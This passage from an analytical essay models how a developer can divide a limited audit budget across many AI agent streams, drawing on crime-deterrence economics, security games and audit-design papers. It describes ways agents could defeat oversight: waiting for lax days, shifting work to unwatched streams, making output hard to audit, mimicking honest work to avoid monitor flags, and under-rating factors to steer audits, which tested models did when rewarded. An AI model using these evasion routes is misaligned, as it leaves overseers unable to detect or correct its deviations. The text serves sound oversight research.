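$$v(p)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p<\tfrac14,\\ H & \text{if } p\ge\tfrac14.\end{cases}$$

As before, its concave envelope rises in a straight line to the corner of the step and then stays flat. The table gives both curves for all hundred streams combined.

| Average audits per day | Harm avoided at the same rate for all (the step) | Harm avoided with the best mix of rates (the envelope) |
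|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | $20H$ |
| 10 | 0 | $40H$ |
| 20 | 0 | $80H$ |
| 24 | 0 | $96H$ |
| 25 | $100H$ | $100H$ |
| 30 | $100H$ | $100H$ |

Auditing streams at different rates helps most when the budget is slightly too small to deter every agent at a single rate. A developer that needs 25 audits a day to deter every agent but has only 24 will deter none of them if it audits all its streams at the same rate.

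### The price of an audit

Let each audit have a price $\lambda$. A stream audited at rate $p$ is then worth $v(p)-\lambda p$ to the developer. Only two rates can be best, because a rate between zero and 25% costs something and deters nobody, and a rate above 25% costs more than it needs to. Not auditing is worth zero, and auditing at 25% is worth $H-\lambda/4$. The highest value of the Lagrangian for all hundred streams, including the ten audits the developer already has, is therefore

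$$V(\lambda)=10\lambda+100\,\max\left(0,\;H-\frac{\lambda}{4}\right).$$

The dual value $V$ equals $100H-15\lambda$ when the price $\lambda$ is below $4H$ and $10\lambda$ when it is above. The first expression falls as the price rises and the second grows, so the minimum is $V=40H$, at $\lambda=4H$. The developer achieves this value by auditing 40 streams at 25%. If every stream had to have the same fixed rate, the developer would achieve nothing, so the duality gap would be $40H$.

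The price is $4H$ because one more audit a day is enough to watch four more streams at 25%, which avoids $4H$ of harm. The developer should therefore pay for more auditing as long as an audit costs less than $4H$, until it has 25 audits a day, after which another audit adds no value.

The algorithm that adjusts prices step by step also reaches the right mix here. Suppose $H=1$, the price starts at 3.92, and the step size is 1. At that price the best rate is 25%, which exceeds the budget of 0.10 audits per stream by 0.15, so the price rises to 4.07. Now the best rate is zero, which leaves 0.10 unused, so the price falls to 3.97. In the next three rounds the best rates are 25%, zero and zero, and the price returns to 3.92. The algorithm has used the 25% rate in two of the five rounds, or 40% of the time. At this share the rises and falls in the price cancel, since $0.15\times 0.4=0.10\times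 0.6$. Smaller and smaller steps would bring the price itself to 4.

### A lottery or a list

The developer can reach $40H$ without choosing streams at random, by keeping to a fixed list of 40. The choice of which piece of work to audit on a given day still has to be random. The lottery over regimes deters exactly as many agents as the list. Eeckhout and colleagues make the same point about police who announce speed checks on different roads in turn. They suggest that the police rotate to share the burden fairly among drivers, since in their model watching one road closely forever would work just as well.

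A developer has less reason to be fair to its agents, but it has other reasons to redraw the list, since a fixed list leaves 60 of its streams permanently unaudited. If it redraws the 40 streams each day, each stream spends about twelve days a month in the strict regime and is audited about three times during those days.

Redrawing the list also creates an experiment. Chance alone decides which streams are strict, so a difference in compliance between the two regimes must come from the regimes. Eeckhout and colleagues use this to estimate the effect of extra resources, dividing the difference in offending between the two groups by the difference in monitoring. In the example, compliance differs by 100 percentage points and the audit rate by 25 percentage points, which gives four deterred streams per audit, the same figure as in the price. The developer can calculate this without knowing the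 rest of the compliance curve or changing its budget.

However, the auditor needs some audits in the lax regime to see what happens there. If it audits lax streams at 1%, its budget covers an average of 37.5 strict streams instead of 40.

### Why at most one stream needs a random regime

Ten audits are exactly enough to cover 40 streams at a rate of 25%. Usually the budget doesn't divide evenly, and a lottery can use the leftover audits. Suppose the developer always has an average of 0.1 audits per stream per day.

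| Streams | Average audits per day | Best fixed list | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | $0.4H$ |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | $0.8H$ |
| 7 | 0.7 | $2H$ | $2.8H$ |
| 102 | 10.2 | $40H$ | $40.8H$ |

With one stream, all the value comes from the lottery. The lottery adds 40% with seven streams and 2% with 102, because only one stream ever needs a random regime. Suppose two streams both had average audit rates strictly between zero and 25%. The developer could move audits from one to the other until one of them reached zero or 25%. The total value wouldn't change, because on the straight part of the envelope the first stream loses as much as the second gains. The developer can repeat this until at most one stream has a rate in between, and only that stream needs a lottery.

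This is a case of the Shapley-Folkman theorem. Take several sets of points in a space of $d$ dimensions, add to each set all mixtures of its points, and then sum one point from each enlarged set. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) states that the same total can be reached with mixtures from at most $d$ of the sets and original points from all the others. Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman worked out the theorem in private correspondence, and Ross Starr first published it in 1969, according to *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017). Starr needed it to study markets with non-convex preferences, where it shows that the trouble caused by each trader's preferences becomes small compared with the market. In 1976 Aubin and Ekeland used it to limit the duality gap of problems that add up many separate terms under a few shared constraints.

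Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, give a sharper limit. They measure a term's non-convexity by the largest distance between its curve and its envelope. If at most $m$ shared constraints can bind at once, the best fixed solution falls short of the envelope by at most the sum of the $m$ largest of these distances, whereas Aubin and Ekeland's limit was $m+1$ times the largest distance. The developer has one budget, and its step is at most $H$ from the envelope, so the best list loses less than $H$ compared with the best lottery, however many streams there are. If coding, research and customer work each had their own auditors with a separate limit, up to three streams could need a random regime.

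Udell and Boyd also point out that a developer who replaces each step with its envelope and then computes the best rates may get an unhelpful answer. Every way of dividing the ten audits is equally good on the straight line, including 10% for everyone. In their example, which matches this one apart from its units, the even split can lose almost everything. With 24.9 audits a day, an even rate of 24.9% deters nobody, but a list can cover 99 streams. Their remedy is to pick a random direction and choose, among all the solutions that look equally good, the one farthest in that direction. With probability one, this is a corner of the set of solutions, where at most one stream has an intermediate rate. The developer uses this randomness only to compute the list, not to carry out the audits.

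### How the scheme breaks

Agents have to know which regime they are in, as in the example of the brown-eyed citizens. Otherwise they respond to the average audit rate, here 10%, and all of them deviate.

But an agent that knows its regime may wait. Suppose each stream produces one opportunity to deviate each day, and an agent can keep an unused opportunity for later. In the strict regime, deviating gains it nothing on average, while waiting for a lax day will eventually bring it 1. If an opportunity lasts until the next day with probability $s$, the share that agents never use is

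$$1-\frac{0.6}{1-0.4s}.$$

With $s=0$, when opportunities disappear overnight, the share is 40%, as before. It falls to 25% when half of them last until the next day and to about 6% when nine in ten do. When opportunities last, such as the chance to leak a file that sits on a server for months, the lottery mostly delays deviations instead of preventing them.

A fixed list of strict and lax streams gives agents no reason to wait for laxer auditing, because a strict stream never becomes lax. But if agents can pass risky work to a lax stream, a fixed list makes this easier, because they only have to learn once which streams are lax. Whether a fixed list is safer than a changing one depends on whether agents can more easily delay their deviations or move them between streams.

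An average of ten audits a day is a looser limit than ten audits every day, and the difference matters because auditors usually can't save unused time for another day. If the developer drew each stream's regime and each audit independently, it would need more than ten audits on about 42% of days. If it drew one regime for all the streams, they would all be strict on the same four days in ten, and it would need 25 audits on average on those days and none on the others.

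With many streams, the developer can easily keep the number of audits at ten a day by drawing exactly 40 strict streams and then exactly ten of those to audit. Each strict stream still has a one-in-four chance of being audited. This isn't possible with a single stream, which has to be audited on about one day in ten, on no fixed schedule, so an auditor has to be on call.

### When agents differ

So far every agent has had the same threshold. If agents gain different amounts from deviating, the compliance curve rises gradually, and whether to concentrate audits depends on the curve's shape. Suppose the thresholds lie between zero and 50% and the developer can't tell which agent has which threshold. The table shows how many of the hundred agents comply under three ways of using ten audits.

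| Thresholds | 10% on all 100 streams | 25% on 40 streams | 50% on 20 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 25% | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Mostly low | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Spread evenly | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mostly high | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Clustered around 25% | 8 | 20 | 20 |

(If $x$ is twice the audit rate, the share that complies is $1-(1-x)^2$ in the second row, $x$ in the third and $x^2$ in the fourth. In the last row the number of agents with a given threshold rises in a straight line up to 25% and falls in a straight line after it.)

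Spreading audits evenly is best when most thresholds are low, because the curve is then concave. When most are high, the curve is convex, and the developer does best to audit a few streams as heavily as is useful and ignore the rest. Eeckhout and colleagues prove both results for crime in general. They also prove that unless the curve is concave everywhere, a crackdown is best for at least one budget.

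The last row is probably closer to a real group of agents than the first. The best plan there is to audit about 28 streams at 35%, which deters about 23 agents. That rate is well above the average threshold of 25% because auditing at 25% would fail to deter half the agents in the streams it covers. Because thresholds vary, the developer can deter only 23 agents instead of 40, but concentrating audits still deters almost three times as many as spreading them evenly.

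A developer that doesn't know its compliance curve can therefore be wrong whether it concentrates its audits or spreads them. Concentrating them when most thresholds are low deters 30 agents instead of 36. Spreading them when all thresholds are at 25% is a much worse mistake in these examples, because it deters none instead of 40.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) reached a similar conclusion about exams. Teachers can announce exactly what a test will cover, which Lazear compares with telling drivers where the police are, or they can leave the whole subject open. If learning takes students a lot of effort, a small chance that any given topic comes up won't make them study it, so the teacher should concentrate the incentive by announcing the topics. If learning takes little effort, the small chance is enough, and announcing the topics only leads students to skip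 the rest.

The same contrast holds for the hundred streams. At a threshold of 25%, auditing every stream at an even rate of 10% deters no agents, while announcing that only 40 streams will be audited deters the agents on those 40. If the agents gained only 0.2 from deviating, the threshold would be about 6%. The even rate would then deter all hundred agents, and announcing that only 40 streams will be audited would leave the other 60 agents free to deviate.

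Lazear's scheme never tests the topics outside the announced part. Eeckhout and colleagues object that this is too strict in general, because lightly monitoring the lax group can increase compliance. Suppose 30 of the hundred agents have a threshold of 2% and the other 70 have a threshold of 25%, and the developer can't tell them apart. If it audits 40 streams at 25% and ignores the rest, 40 agents comply. If it audits about 35 streams at 25% and all the others at 2%, it still uses ten audits, but about 54 agents comply, because the light audits are enough to deter the agents who are only slightly tempted. Requiring the lax rate to be zero also makes the strict rate too low when the curve is smooth.

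### Crackdowns on Belgian highways

Eeckhout and colleagues compared their theory with police records from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003. The police announced radar checks in newspapers, on the radio and online, naming a section of highway about 30 to 40 kilometers long and a six-hour window. They hid the radar, ran it for about three of the six hours, and didn't say which direction of traffic it covered. A driver on an announced section therefore had roughly a one-in-four chance of passing the radar. The average chance was between 20% and 24%, compared with 1% to 2% at other times.

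These are regimes in the sense of the hundred-stream example. Drivers knew which regime they were in but not whether the radar was checking speeds at that moment. They also had little reason to avoid it. Country roads were slower than the highway at the legal limit. Keeping to the limit on a whole section added about three minutes to a speeding driver's trip, while driving outside the window could mean shifting the trip by up to three hours. An AI agent may give up much less by waiting for a lax day.

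The theory predicts that a larger budget will bring more crackdowns of the same intensity. This is because, as the budget grows, the developer or the police move along the straight line in the envelope by enlarging the strict group, while the rates at the line's two ends stay the same. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets the police could issue rose from about 34,000 to 78,000 a year, for reasons unrelated to speeding. Announced checks rose from 66 to 337, out of 5,475 combinations of road section and time window in a year. On the A14, the highway with the most checks, the chance of passing a radar during an announced check was 26% in 2000 and 24% in 2002.

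The effect on drivers was modest. After adjusting for traffic, weekday, season and holidays, the announcements reduced the share of drivers who sped by 8% to 10% on the A14, where about 5% normally did. On a second highway, where about 3% sped, the reduction was 5% to 16%, depending on the method. On the third, a short road to the port, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The chance of passing a radar had risen about 15-fold on the A14 and 24-fold on the second highway, so most speeders ignored even a large increase. The data show no sudden jump like the one in the hundred-stream example.

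The data also don't show that crackdowns worked better than an even rate would have. The police used only two levels of monitoring, so the records show two points on the compliance curve but not its shape between them. Eeckhout and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the shape directly. They infer that the curve must have an inward bump because the police chose two widely separated rates and kept to them. This inference assumes that the police had found the best policy. The records are better evidence that an organization can run crackdowns for years, and that people respond to an announced rate, than that crackdowns work better than an even rate.

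They count against the rival explanation that announcements worked by reminding drivers that radar exists. If that were true, speeding should also have fallen on other roads on the same days, and it didn't.

The Belgian police also faced a different constraint from the developer's. Running the radar cost them almost nothing, but they could process only a limited number of tickets. This favors crackdowns even more, because heavy monitoring reduces the number of offenders to process. If a developer had automatic checks that cost nothing, and its experts only had to examine confirmed deviations, it could check all hundred streams at 25%. Every agent would then comply, leaving no deviations for the experts to examine.

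### When the developer can also pay

The agents in these examples responded only to audits. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan study a principal that divides inspections among many agents and also pays each of them. The agents represent companies, such as drug makers and technology platforms, that might skip safety measures to save money.

Each agent chooses a level of effort and whether to take a safety measure that costs it $\kappa_S$. Effort level $i$ costs $c_i$ and produces $R_i$ on average. The agent receives a share $\gamma$ of what it produces. If it skips the safety measure, a disaster happens with probability $\alpha$, and separately the principal inspects with probability $\beta$. Either one leaves the agent with no pay. The agent takes the safety measure and makes effort $i$ if, for every effort level $j$,

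$$\gamma R_i-c_i-\kappa_S\;\ge\;(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)\,\gamma R_j-c_j.$$

(It must also prefer effort $i$ to other levels of effort with the safety measure in place.)

Suppose there is only one level of effort, which costs nothing and produces 10. The safety measure costs 1, and without it a disaster happens 5% of the time. An agent that receives half the output has 5 to lose, so it will take the safety measure only if skipping it carries at least a 20% chance of losing that 5. The risk of disaster supplies part of that chance, and the principal has to inspect with a probability of about 16% to supply the rest. If the agent received the whole output, about 5% would be enough. But no share of the output would make the agent take the safety measure without inspections, because a 5% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of only 0.5. Fallah and Jordan prove in general that pay that is a share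 of output can't replace inspections when disasters are rare enough.

Pay and inspections are otherwise substitutes. If inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays more. If the safety measure becomes more expensive for the agent, the principal also pays more, but the inspection rate can go up or down, since the higher pay gives the agent more to lose.

The value of inspecting one agent follows a more complicated curve here than a single step. More inspections let the principal pay the agent a smaller share, and the first ones save the most, so the curve starts out concave. Eventually the share is so small that the agent switches to a lower level of effort, and output drops. The principal wouldn't use further inspections until the savings on pay made up for the lost output, so the curve stays level for a while and then rises along another concave piece. Fallah and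 Jordan call this shape piecewise concave. Wherever a level stretch turns upward, randomizing between fewer and more inspections could give a higher average value than a fixed number in between.

As a result, it can be best to treat identical agents differently. In one of their numerical examples, the principal has ten percentage points of inspection to divide between two identical agents, beyond the minimum each needs. If it adds five points to each, it earns less than 1.3 from each agent. If it adds all ten to one agent, it earns more than 3 from that agent and roughly nothing from the other.

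Fallah and Jordan treat dividing the budget among many agents as a knapsack problem. Each possible inspection rate for an agent is an item whose weight is the rate and whose value is what the principal earns at that rate. The principal picks one item for each agent, and the total weight can't exceed the number of inspections available. The algorithm finds the best plan for one agent at every possible budget, then adds the other agents one at a time, trying every way to split each budget between the new agent and those already included. With rates rounded to a fine enough grid, the result is as close to the optimum as the principal likes, and the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of agents.

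A small example shows when this is worth the effort. Suppose a developer has three streams and an average of 0.6 audits a day.

| Stream | Harm avoided by deterrence | Deterrence threshold | Harm avoided per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Research | 2 | 25% | 8 |
| Coding | 3 | 50% | 6 |

If the developer works down the list in order of harm avoided per audit, it covers the customer and research streams, has too few audits left for the coding stream, and avoids a harm of 3. The knapsack method selects the customer and coding streams, which together use exactly 0.6 audits, and avoids 4. A lottery that covers customer and research every day and coding every other day avoids 4.5 on average. But with ten streams of each kind and six audits a day, working down the list covers all the customer and research streams and five of the coding streams, and avoids 45, which no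 lottery can beat. The knapsack calculation, like the lottery, is mainly useful when there are few streams.

Fallah and Jordan also show how to turn the chosen rates into assignments for a fixed number of inspectors. The first inspector takes agents in order until their rates add up to one, then picks one at random, with those rates as the probabilities. If the last agent's rate only partly fits, the second inspector takes over the remainder, but may visit that agent only when the first inspector has picked someone else. Each agent is then inspected at exactly its intended rate, and never twice in the same round. With 40 streams at 25%, each of ten auditors gets four streams to choose from. An agent that learns of an audit elsewhere in its group of four knows it won't be audited that day, which is a weakness for a developer. Drawing new groups each day and keeping them secret would help.

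### Agents that are costly to inspect

In their case study, Fallah and Jordan consider agents that are identical except that half of them cost the principal more to inspect. They assume that the principal could keep any agent safe through pay alone. If the number of inspectors stays fixed and there are enough agents, the principal inspects only agents in the cheap half and gives the expensive half higher pay instead. This holds even if the difference in cost is small, because with so many agents the principal can use all its inspectors on the cheap ones.

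This gives agents a reason to make themselves hard to inspect. Those that manage it escape inspection and earn more.

The same thing happens with the hundred streams, but the result is worse. Suppose an audit takes one hour in half the streams and two hours in the rest, and the developer has ten hours a day. Deterring an agent takes a quarter of an hour a day in the first half and half an hour in the second, so the developer will choose all 40 strict streams from the first half. With neither audits nor pay to deter them, the agents in the second half all deviate. Auditors will skip agents whose logs are long and whose code is hard to follow, and if training rewards agents for gains they make while unwatched, they could come to favor such work.

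The two-hour streams would come first if deterrence avoided more than twice as much harm in a two-hour stream as in a one-hour stream. A developer could also penalize an agent for the time its work takes to audit, so that the agent no longer benefits from making its work hard to check.

### Attackers who choose their target

Concentrating audits on the 40-stream list works because each agent is tied to its own stream. Against an attacker who can choose among streams, spreading the audits evenly works better. An outsider who wants to misuse one of the hundred agents, and who knows the audit rates, will pick one of the 60 unwatched streams and gain 1 for certain. If every stream is audited at a rate of 10%, the same attacker expects to gain 0.6. Deterring the attack would take 25 audits a day, but an even rate is the best that ten audits can do when all the streams are equally attractive.

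Game theorists study this situation as a Stackelberg security game. A defender commits to the probability of protecting each target, and an attacker then observes those probabilities and picks one target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to plan patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, February 2026) proposes using them for AI oversight. A developer could randomize which human feedback it rechecks for poisoned data, how it divides reviewers among areas such as medicine and coding before a release, and which models it trusts with which tasks. The attackers in the proposal are mostly people, such as annotators who corrupt training data, or worst-case failures that the defender treats as deliberate.

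When targets differ in value, the developer should make them equally attractive to the attacker. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5 in ten of the hundred streams and 1 in the other 90, and the attacker loses 3 if caught in any stream. If the developer audits every stream at 10%, the attacker picks a valuable one and expects to gain 4.2. Auditing the valuable streams at about 53% and the others at about 5% still takes ten audits, but it reduces the attacker's expected gain to 0.79 in every stream.

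The proposal contains no experiments. To calculate such rates, the developer has to know what an attack on each target is worth, and Kim and colleagues list estimating these values among the main unsolved difficulties. They also assume that attackers see the whole audit policy, though they point out that in practice attackers see only part of it. They defend the assumption as cautious, since a policy that works against a well-informed attacker is likely to work against others. That reasoning applies to spreading audits evenly but not to the 40-stream list, which deters no agents if they don't know which regime they are under.

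## Audits that follow warning signs and audits drawn blindly

So far the developer has audited blindly, choosing work without looking at it first. Suppose a cheap automatic monitor reads everything the hundred agents produce each day, and flags 60% of deviations and 5% of honest work. If every agent complies, the monitor flags five pieces a day on average, and the developer can audit them all with half its budget of ten. An agent that deviates then faces a 60% chance of an audit and expects to lose $0.6\times 3-0.4\times 1=1.4$, so every agent has reason to comply. Blind audits would have to cover 25 pieces a day to remove the expected gain from deviating.

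Flags save so much audit time because deterrence depends on the chance that the developer audits a deviation. Auditing honest work takes time without raising that chance, and auditors who follow a good monitor's flags do less of it.

### When flags outnumber auditors

The same monitor and ten audits fail if all the agents deviate together. The monitor then flags 60 pieces a day, the auditors reach one in six of them, and a deviation has only a 10% chance of being audited. An agent therefore does better by deviating, just as it does better by complying when all the others comply. Deviating becomes the better choice once about 35 agents deviate. Copies of one model are likely to change their behavior together, so a developer shouldn't assume that the number of deviating agents will stay below that.

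False alarms can overload the auditors even when every agent is honest. If the monitor flagged 30% of honest work, the auditors could check only a third of the flags, and a deviation would have a 20% chance of being audited, below the 25% threshold. The developer could reach the threshold by raising the share of deviations flagged from 60% to 75%, or by cutting false alarms from 30% to 24%. Once flags exceed the audit budget, only the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate matters, so halving false alarms helps exactly as much as doubling detection. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, similarly find that when a regulator's staff review violations flagged by AI, partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

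### When the agent can steer the audits

These calculations assumed that the monitor flags 60% of deviations whatever the agent does. If an agent deviates only when its work will look ordinary, the monitor flags 5% of its deviations, the same rate as for honest work. A developer that audits only flagged work then leaves the agent an expected gain of $0.95-0.15=0.8$. Blind audits of 10% of all work would reduce that gain to 0.6.

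People adapt to predictable detection. *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied an online art platform that required creators to disclose their use of AI. Evasion rebounded after the platform introduced automatic labels based on metadata, as creators adjusted to the rules. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests for the same adaptation in training by checking whether a model's outputs bunch just below an audit threshold.

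An agent can steer audits most directly when they depend on its own report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the input influenced its answer. If the question is which of two candidates will get a job, the factors include the candidates' identities, their behavior and the requirements of the job. The verifier can check a factor's rating by replacing the factor several times and counting how often the answer changes. Each check requires extra calls to the model, so the verifier can check only some of the factors.

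Let $\Delta_j$ be the true influence of factor $j$, meaning the probability that the answer changes when the verifier replaces it. Let $r_j$ be the model's rating and $a_j$ the probability of an audit. An audit runs $n$ tests and charges the model the squared difference between its rating and the measured share of changed answers. The expected charge is

$$a_j\left[(r_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right].$$

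The second term comes from measurement noise. If a factor has an influence of 0.5, three tests can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even an honest rating of 0.5 is penalized. When $a_j$ is fixed in advance, the model can't avoid this penalty, and it does best by setting $r_j=\Delta_j$.

But a verifier with a small budget may prefer to check the factors that the model calls important. Suppose it divides $k$ audits in proportion to the ratings:

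$$a_j=k\,\frac{r_j}{\sum_l r_l}.$$

If every factor has an influence of 0.5 and each audit runs three tests, an honest model's expected penalty is 0.083 per audit, or $0.083k$ over $k$ audits. A model that rates every factor zero is never audited and so receives no penalty. The scoring rule rewards accuracy on the factors that are audited, but under the audit rule the model's own ratings determine which factors those are.

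Rating everything zero scores better than rating honestly only if some influence lies strictly between 0 and 1. Influences of exactly 0 or 1 have no measurement noise, so honest ratings incur no penalty and the two strategies tie. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rational model would rate everything zero, but they illustrate this with a hiring question in which every influence is 0 or 1, where their formula gives honest ratings the same score.

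Rewarding the model for each positive rating that the verifier audits creates the opposite problem. Suppose the bonus is 0.25 and a factor has no influence. A positive rating of $r$ then earns $0.25-r^2$ per audit, so the model gains from any false rating below 0.5. In the hiring example, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model offered their bonus would rate the candidates' identities and qualifications at about 0.39 each, although neither affects its answer.

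### A floor of blind audits

Their remedy is to reserve a share $\alpha$ of the audits as a floor, which the verifier spreads evenly over all $m$ factors regardless of the ratings. It divides the rest in proportion to the ratings as before:

$$a_j=\alpha\,\frac{k}{m}+(1-\alpha)\,k\,\frac{r_j}{\sum_l r_l}.$$

The floor uses part of the existing budget, so it needs no extra audits. In the example with influences of 0.5, an honest model's expected loss is still $0.083k$. A silent model now faces $\alpha k$ audits, with an average loss of 0.333 per audit (0.25 from the false rating plus 0.083 from noise). The honest model has the lower expected loss if the floor exceeds 25% of the budget.

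If all factors have the same influence $\Delta$, the floor has to exceed

$$\alpha^*=\frac{1-\Delta}{1-\Delta+n\Delta}.$$

| Influence of each factor | Floor needed with 3 tests per audit | Floor needed with 10 tests per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 4% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues call the threshold small and recommend a floor of about 10%. That is enough for factors with a strong influence, but when many factors each matter a little, the verifier needs a much larger floor or more tests per audit. The formula also compares honesty only with complete silence, so the proof doesn't rule out that a model might do better than either by hiding only some factors.

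Zhang and colleagues checked such partial distortions by writing a program that searches for the most profitable ratings and running it on 4,000 sets of influences measured on real models.

| Audit rule | Truthful ratings | Factors hidden | Factors exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

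The 63.1% in the first row makes proportional auditing look better than it is. A factor without influence should get a rating of zero, so a program that rates everything zero rates all such factors truthfully. With the bonus, the program exaggerated exactly 63.1% of factors, which suggests that the truthful ratings in the first row were mostly these zeros and that the program hid nearly every factor that mattered. Some of this hiding may only be due to how the program breaks ties, since three tests often measure an influence of exactly 1.

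On a subsample of 600 cases, the program hid 39.7% of factors under proportional auditing, and adding a 10% floor made 98.4% of ratings truthful. Two other scoring rules gave the same 98.4% with the floor, although the program hid only 26.1% of factors under one of them without the floor. The choice of audit rule therefore mattered much more than the choice of scoring rule. The 10% floor probably worked so well because most of the influences were measured at exactly 0 or 1. In those cases an honest rating incurs no penalty from noise, so even a tiny floor is enough.

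A floor is also useful when nobody is being strategic. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a commercial model, declined to answer a question about ten paragraphs of text and attributed its refusal entirely to one of them. Its answer changed when the verifier altered any of the ten. Zhang and colleagues think the model was mistaken about itself. A verifier that followed the model's ratings would have checked only the one paragraph the model had rated correctly.

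### Tests on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether five commercial models, three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, respond to the audit rule. They told each model to maximize its reward, described the rule, and offered a menu of ratings that included truthful ratings, all zeros, and all high scores. When the menu showed the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly chose all zeros under proportional auditing and truthful ratings under independent auditing.

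This is weak evidence that models respond to audits, because the prompt also told them to "Pick the option with the highest expected reward shown." A model could follow that instruction by finding the largest number in a list. When the menu showed no rewards, the models had to work out the best option from the description. For proportional auditing, the description even mentioned that factors rated zero are almost never checked. Without the rewards shown, the models chose the truth much less often, and the rule affected their choices much less.

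In a third test, the models played repeated rounds and saw their running total. They hid more factors under proportional auditing, as the theory predicts. In 20-round games with the two strongest models, the difference appeared early and lasted. Zhang and colleagues treat these results as evidence only about the direction of the effect. All three tests put the incentive in the prompt, so they can't show what a model would learn if proportional auditing were part of its training.

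### Claims that cost something to understate

Auditing large claims more often than small ones can still be the right policy. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, applicants for a benefit can exaggerate their need, and the principal sets a separate audit rate for each possible claim. Suppose the claims pay 1, 2 or 4, and an applicant caught lying is fined twice the amount claimed. To ensure that no lie is worth more than the lowest honest claim, the principal has to audit just over 25% of the claims for 2, just over 37.5% of the claims for 4, and none of the claims for 1.

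The lowest claims need no minimum audit rate here because an applicant who claims less also receives less. In the game with ratings, by contrast, the model gave up nothing by understating a factor's influence. How safely a report can guide audits therefore depends on what the agent loses by looking harmless. For example, an agent can be audited less often if it asks only for permission to read files and then can't write to them, but not if it keeps full access and merely describes its task as low-risk.

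The audit rates in the example have to be slightly above the thresholds because *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* evaluates each policy by its worst equilibrium, in which applicants who are indifferent between lying and telling the truth lie. In one of the paper's examples, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and the threshold for the larger claim is 25%. Auditing exactly 25% of those claims earns the principal 0.25 per applicant, while auditing slightly more earns it almost 1.875. No audit rate is optimal, since the principal can always gain a little by lowering the rate closer to 25% without reaching it. A developer that estimates a deterrence threshold should likewise set its audit rate somewhat above the estimate.

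The paper also compares fixed audit rates with adaptive ones, which the principal sets after seeing how many applicants made each claim. Under the paper's assumptions, adaptive rates offer no advantage when each audit has a cost. One assumption is that no single applicant can noticeably change the distribution of claims, so each takes the audit rates as given. This may not hold for copies of one model, which can all change their claims at once. If the principal doesn't know the mix of applicants and it changes from round to round, an algorithm can learn good rates, with an average loss per round that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

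When the principal faces a limit on the number of audits instead of a cost for each, it has to choose which large claims to audit. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal that divides a resource among $n$ agents and can audit at most $k$ of them. Each agent wants as much as possible, while the principal wants to give each agent the amount it needs, which only that agent knows. The best scheme sets a cutoff. Agents that claim less than the cutoff receive the cutoff amount and are never audited. The principal audits larger claims at random, with a probability that rises with the claim.

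An agent in the pool gets everything it asked for if an audit confirms its claim, nothing if the audit exposes a lie, and less than it asked for if there is no audit. Honest agents therefore gain from being audited. The principal sets the amounts so that every lie is worth the same to an agent. In an example with two agents and one audit, the cutoff is about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a claim would bring an agent 0.32 without an audit, the principal has to audit it half the time. A liar then expects 0.16, the same as from a small, unaudited claim.

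The scheme sometimes leaves auditors idle, since checking claims below the cutoff has no benefit. With many agents, a fixed audit capacity and a cost per audit lead to the same solution. A developer could structure permissions the same way, giving every agent a basic set without an audit and granting larger requests in full only after an audit. But both models concern hidden facts about what an agent needs or deserves. They don't cover an agent that asks for the right permissions and then misuses them, so the developer still has to audit what agents do with their access.

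### Dividing the budget between flags and blind audits

Agarwal and colleagues propose a training design that combines both kinds of audit. A cheap auditor model screens every answer another model gives, and a more expensive judge, such as a human or a debate between models, reviews every answer the auditor flags. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model sees it. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can be penalized, so the auditor can't do well simply by flagging nothing.

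In the running case, auditing the five flagged pieces of work leaves five audits a day for the other 95, a rate of about 5.3%. The two kinds of audit together deter an agent as long as the monitor flags at least 21% of even the agent's least suspicious deviations. If the agent can make a deviation look exactly like honest work, the chance of an audit is only 10%, and the agent gains by deviating. Agarwal and colleagues likewise point out that random review gives every error some chance of being exposed but doesn't by itself guarantee deterrence.

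The developer could instead concentrate its blind audits, as it did with the list of 40 streams. The table compares four ways of using ten audits a day, assuming that agents know which streams are strict and that flags don't overwhelm the auditors.

| Use of ten audits | Agents that comply if the monitor flags 60% of deviations | Agents that comply if deviations look like honest work |
|---|---|---|
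| Blind audits of 10% of all work | 0 | 0 |
| Blind audits of 25% of the work in 40 streams | 40 | 40 |
| All flagged work, and 5.3% of the rest | 100 | 0 |
| All flagged work, and enough blind audits to reach 25% in 25 streams | 100 | 25 |

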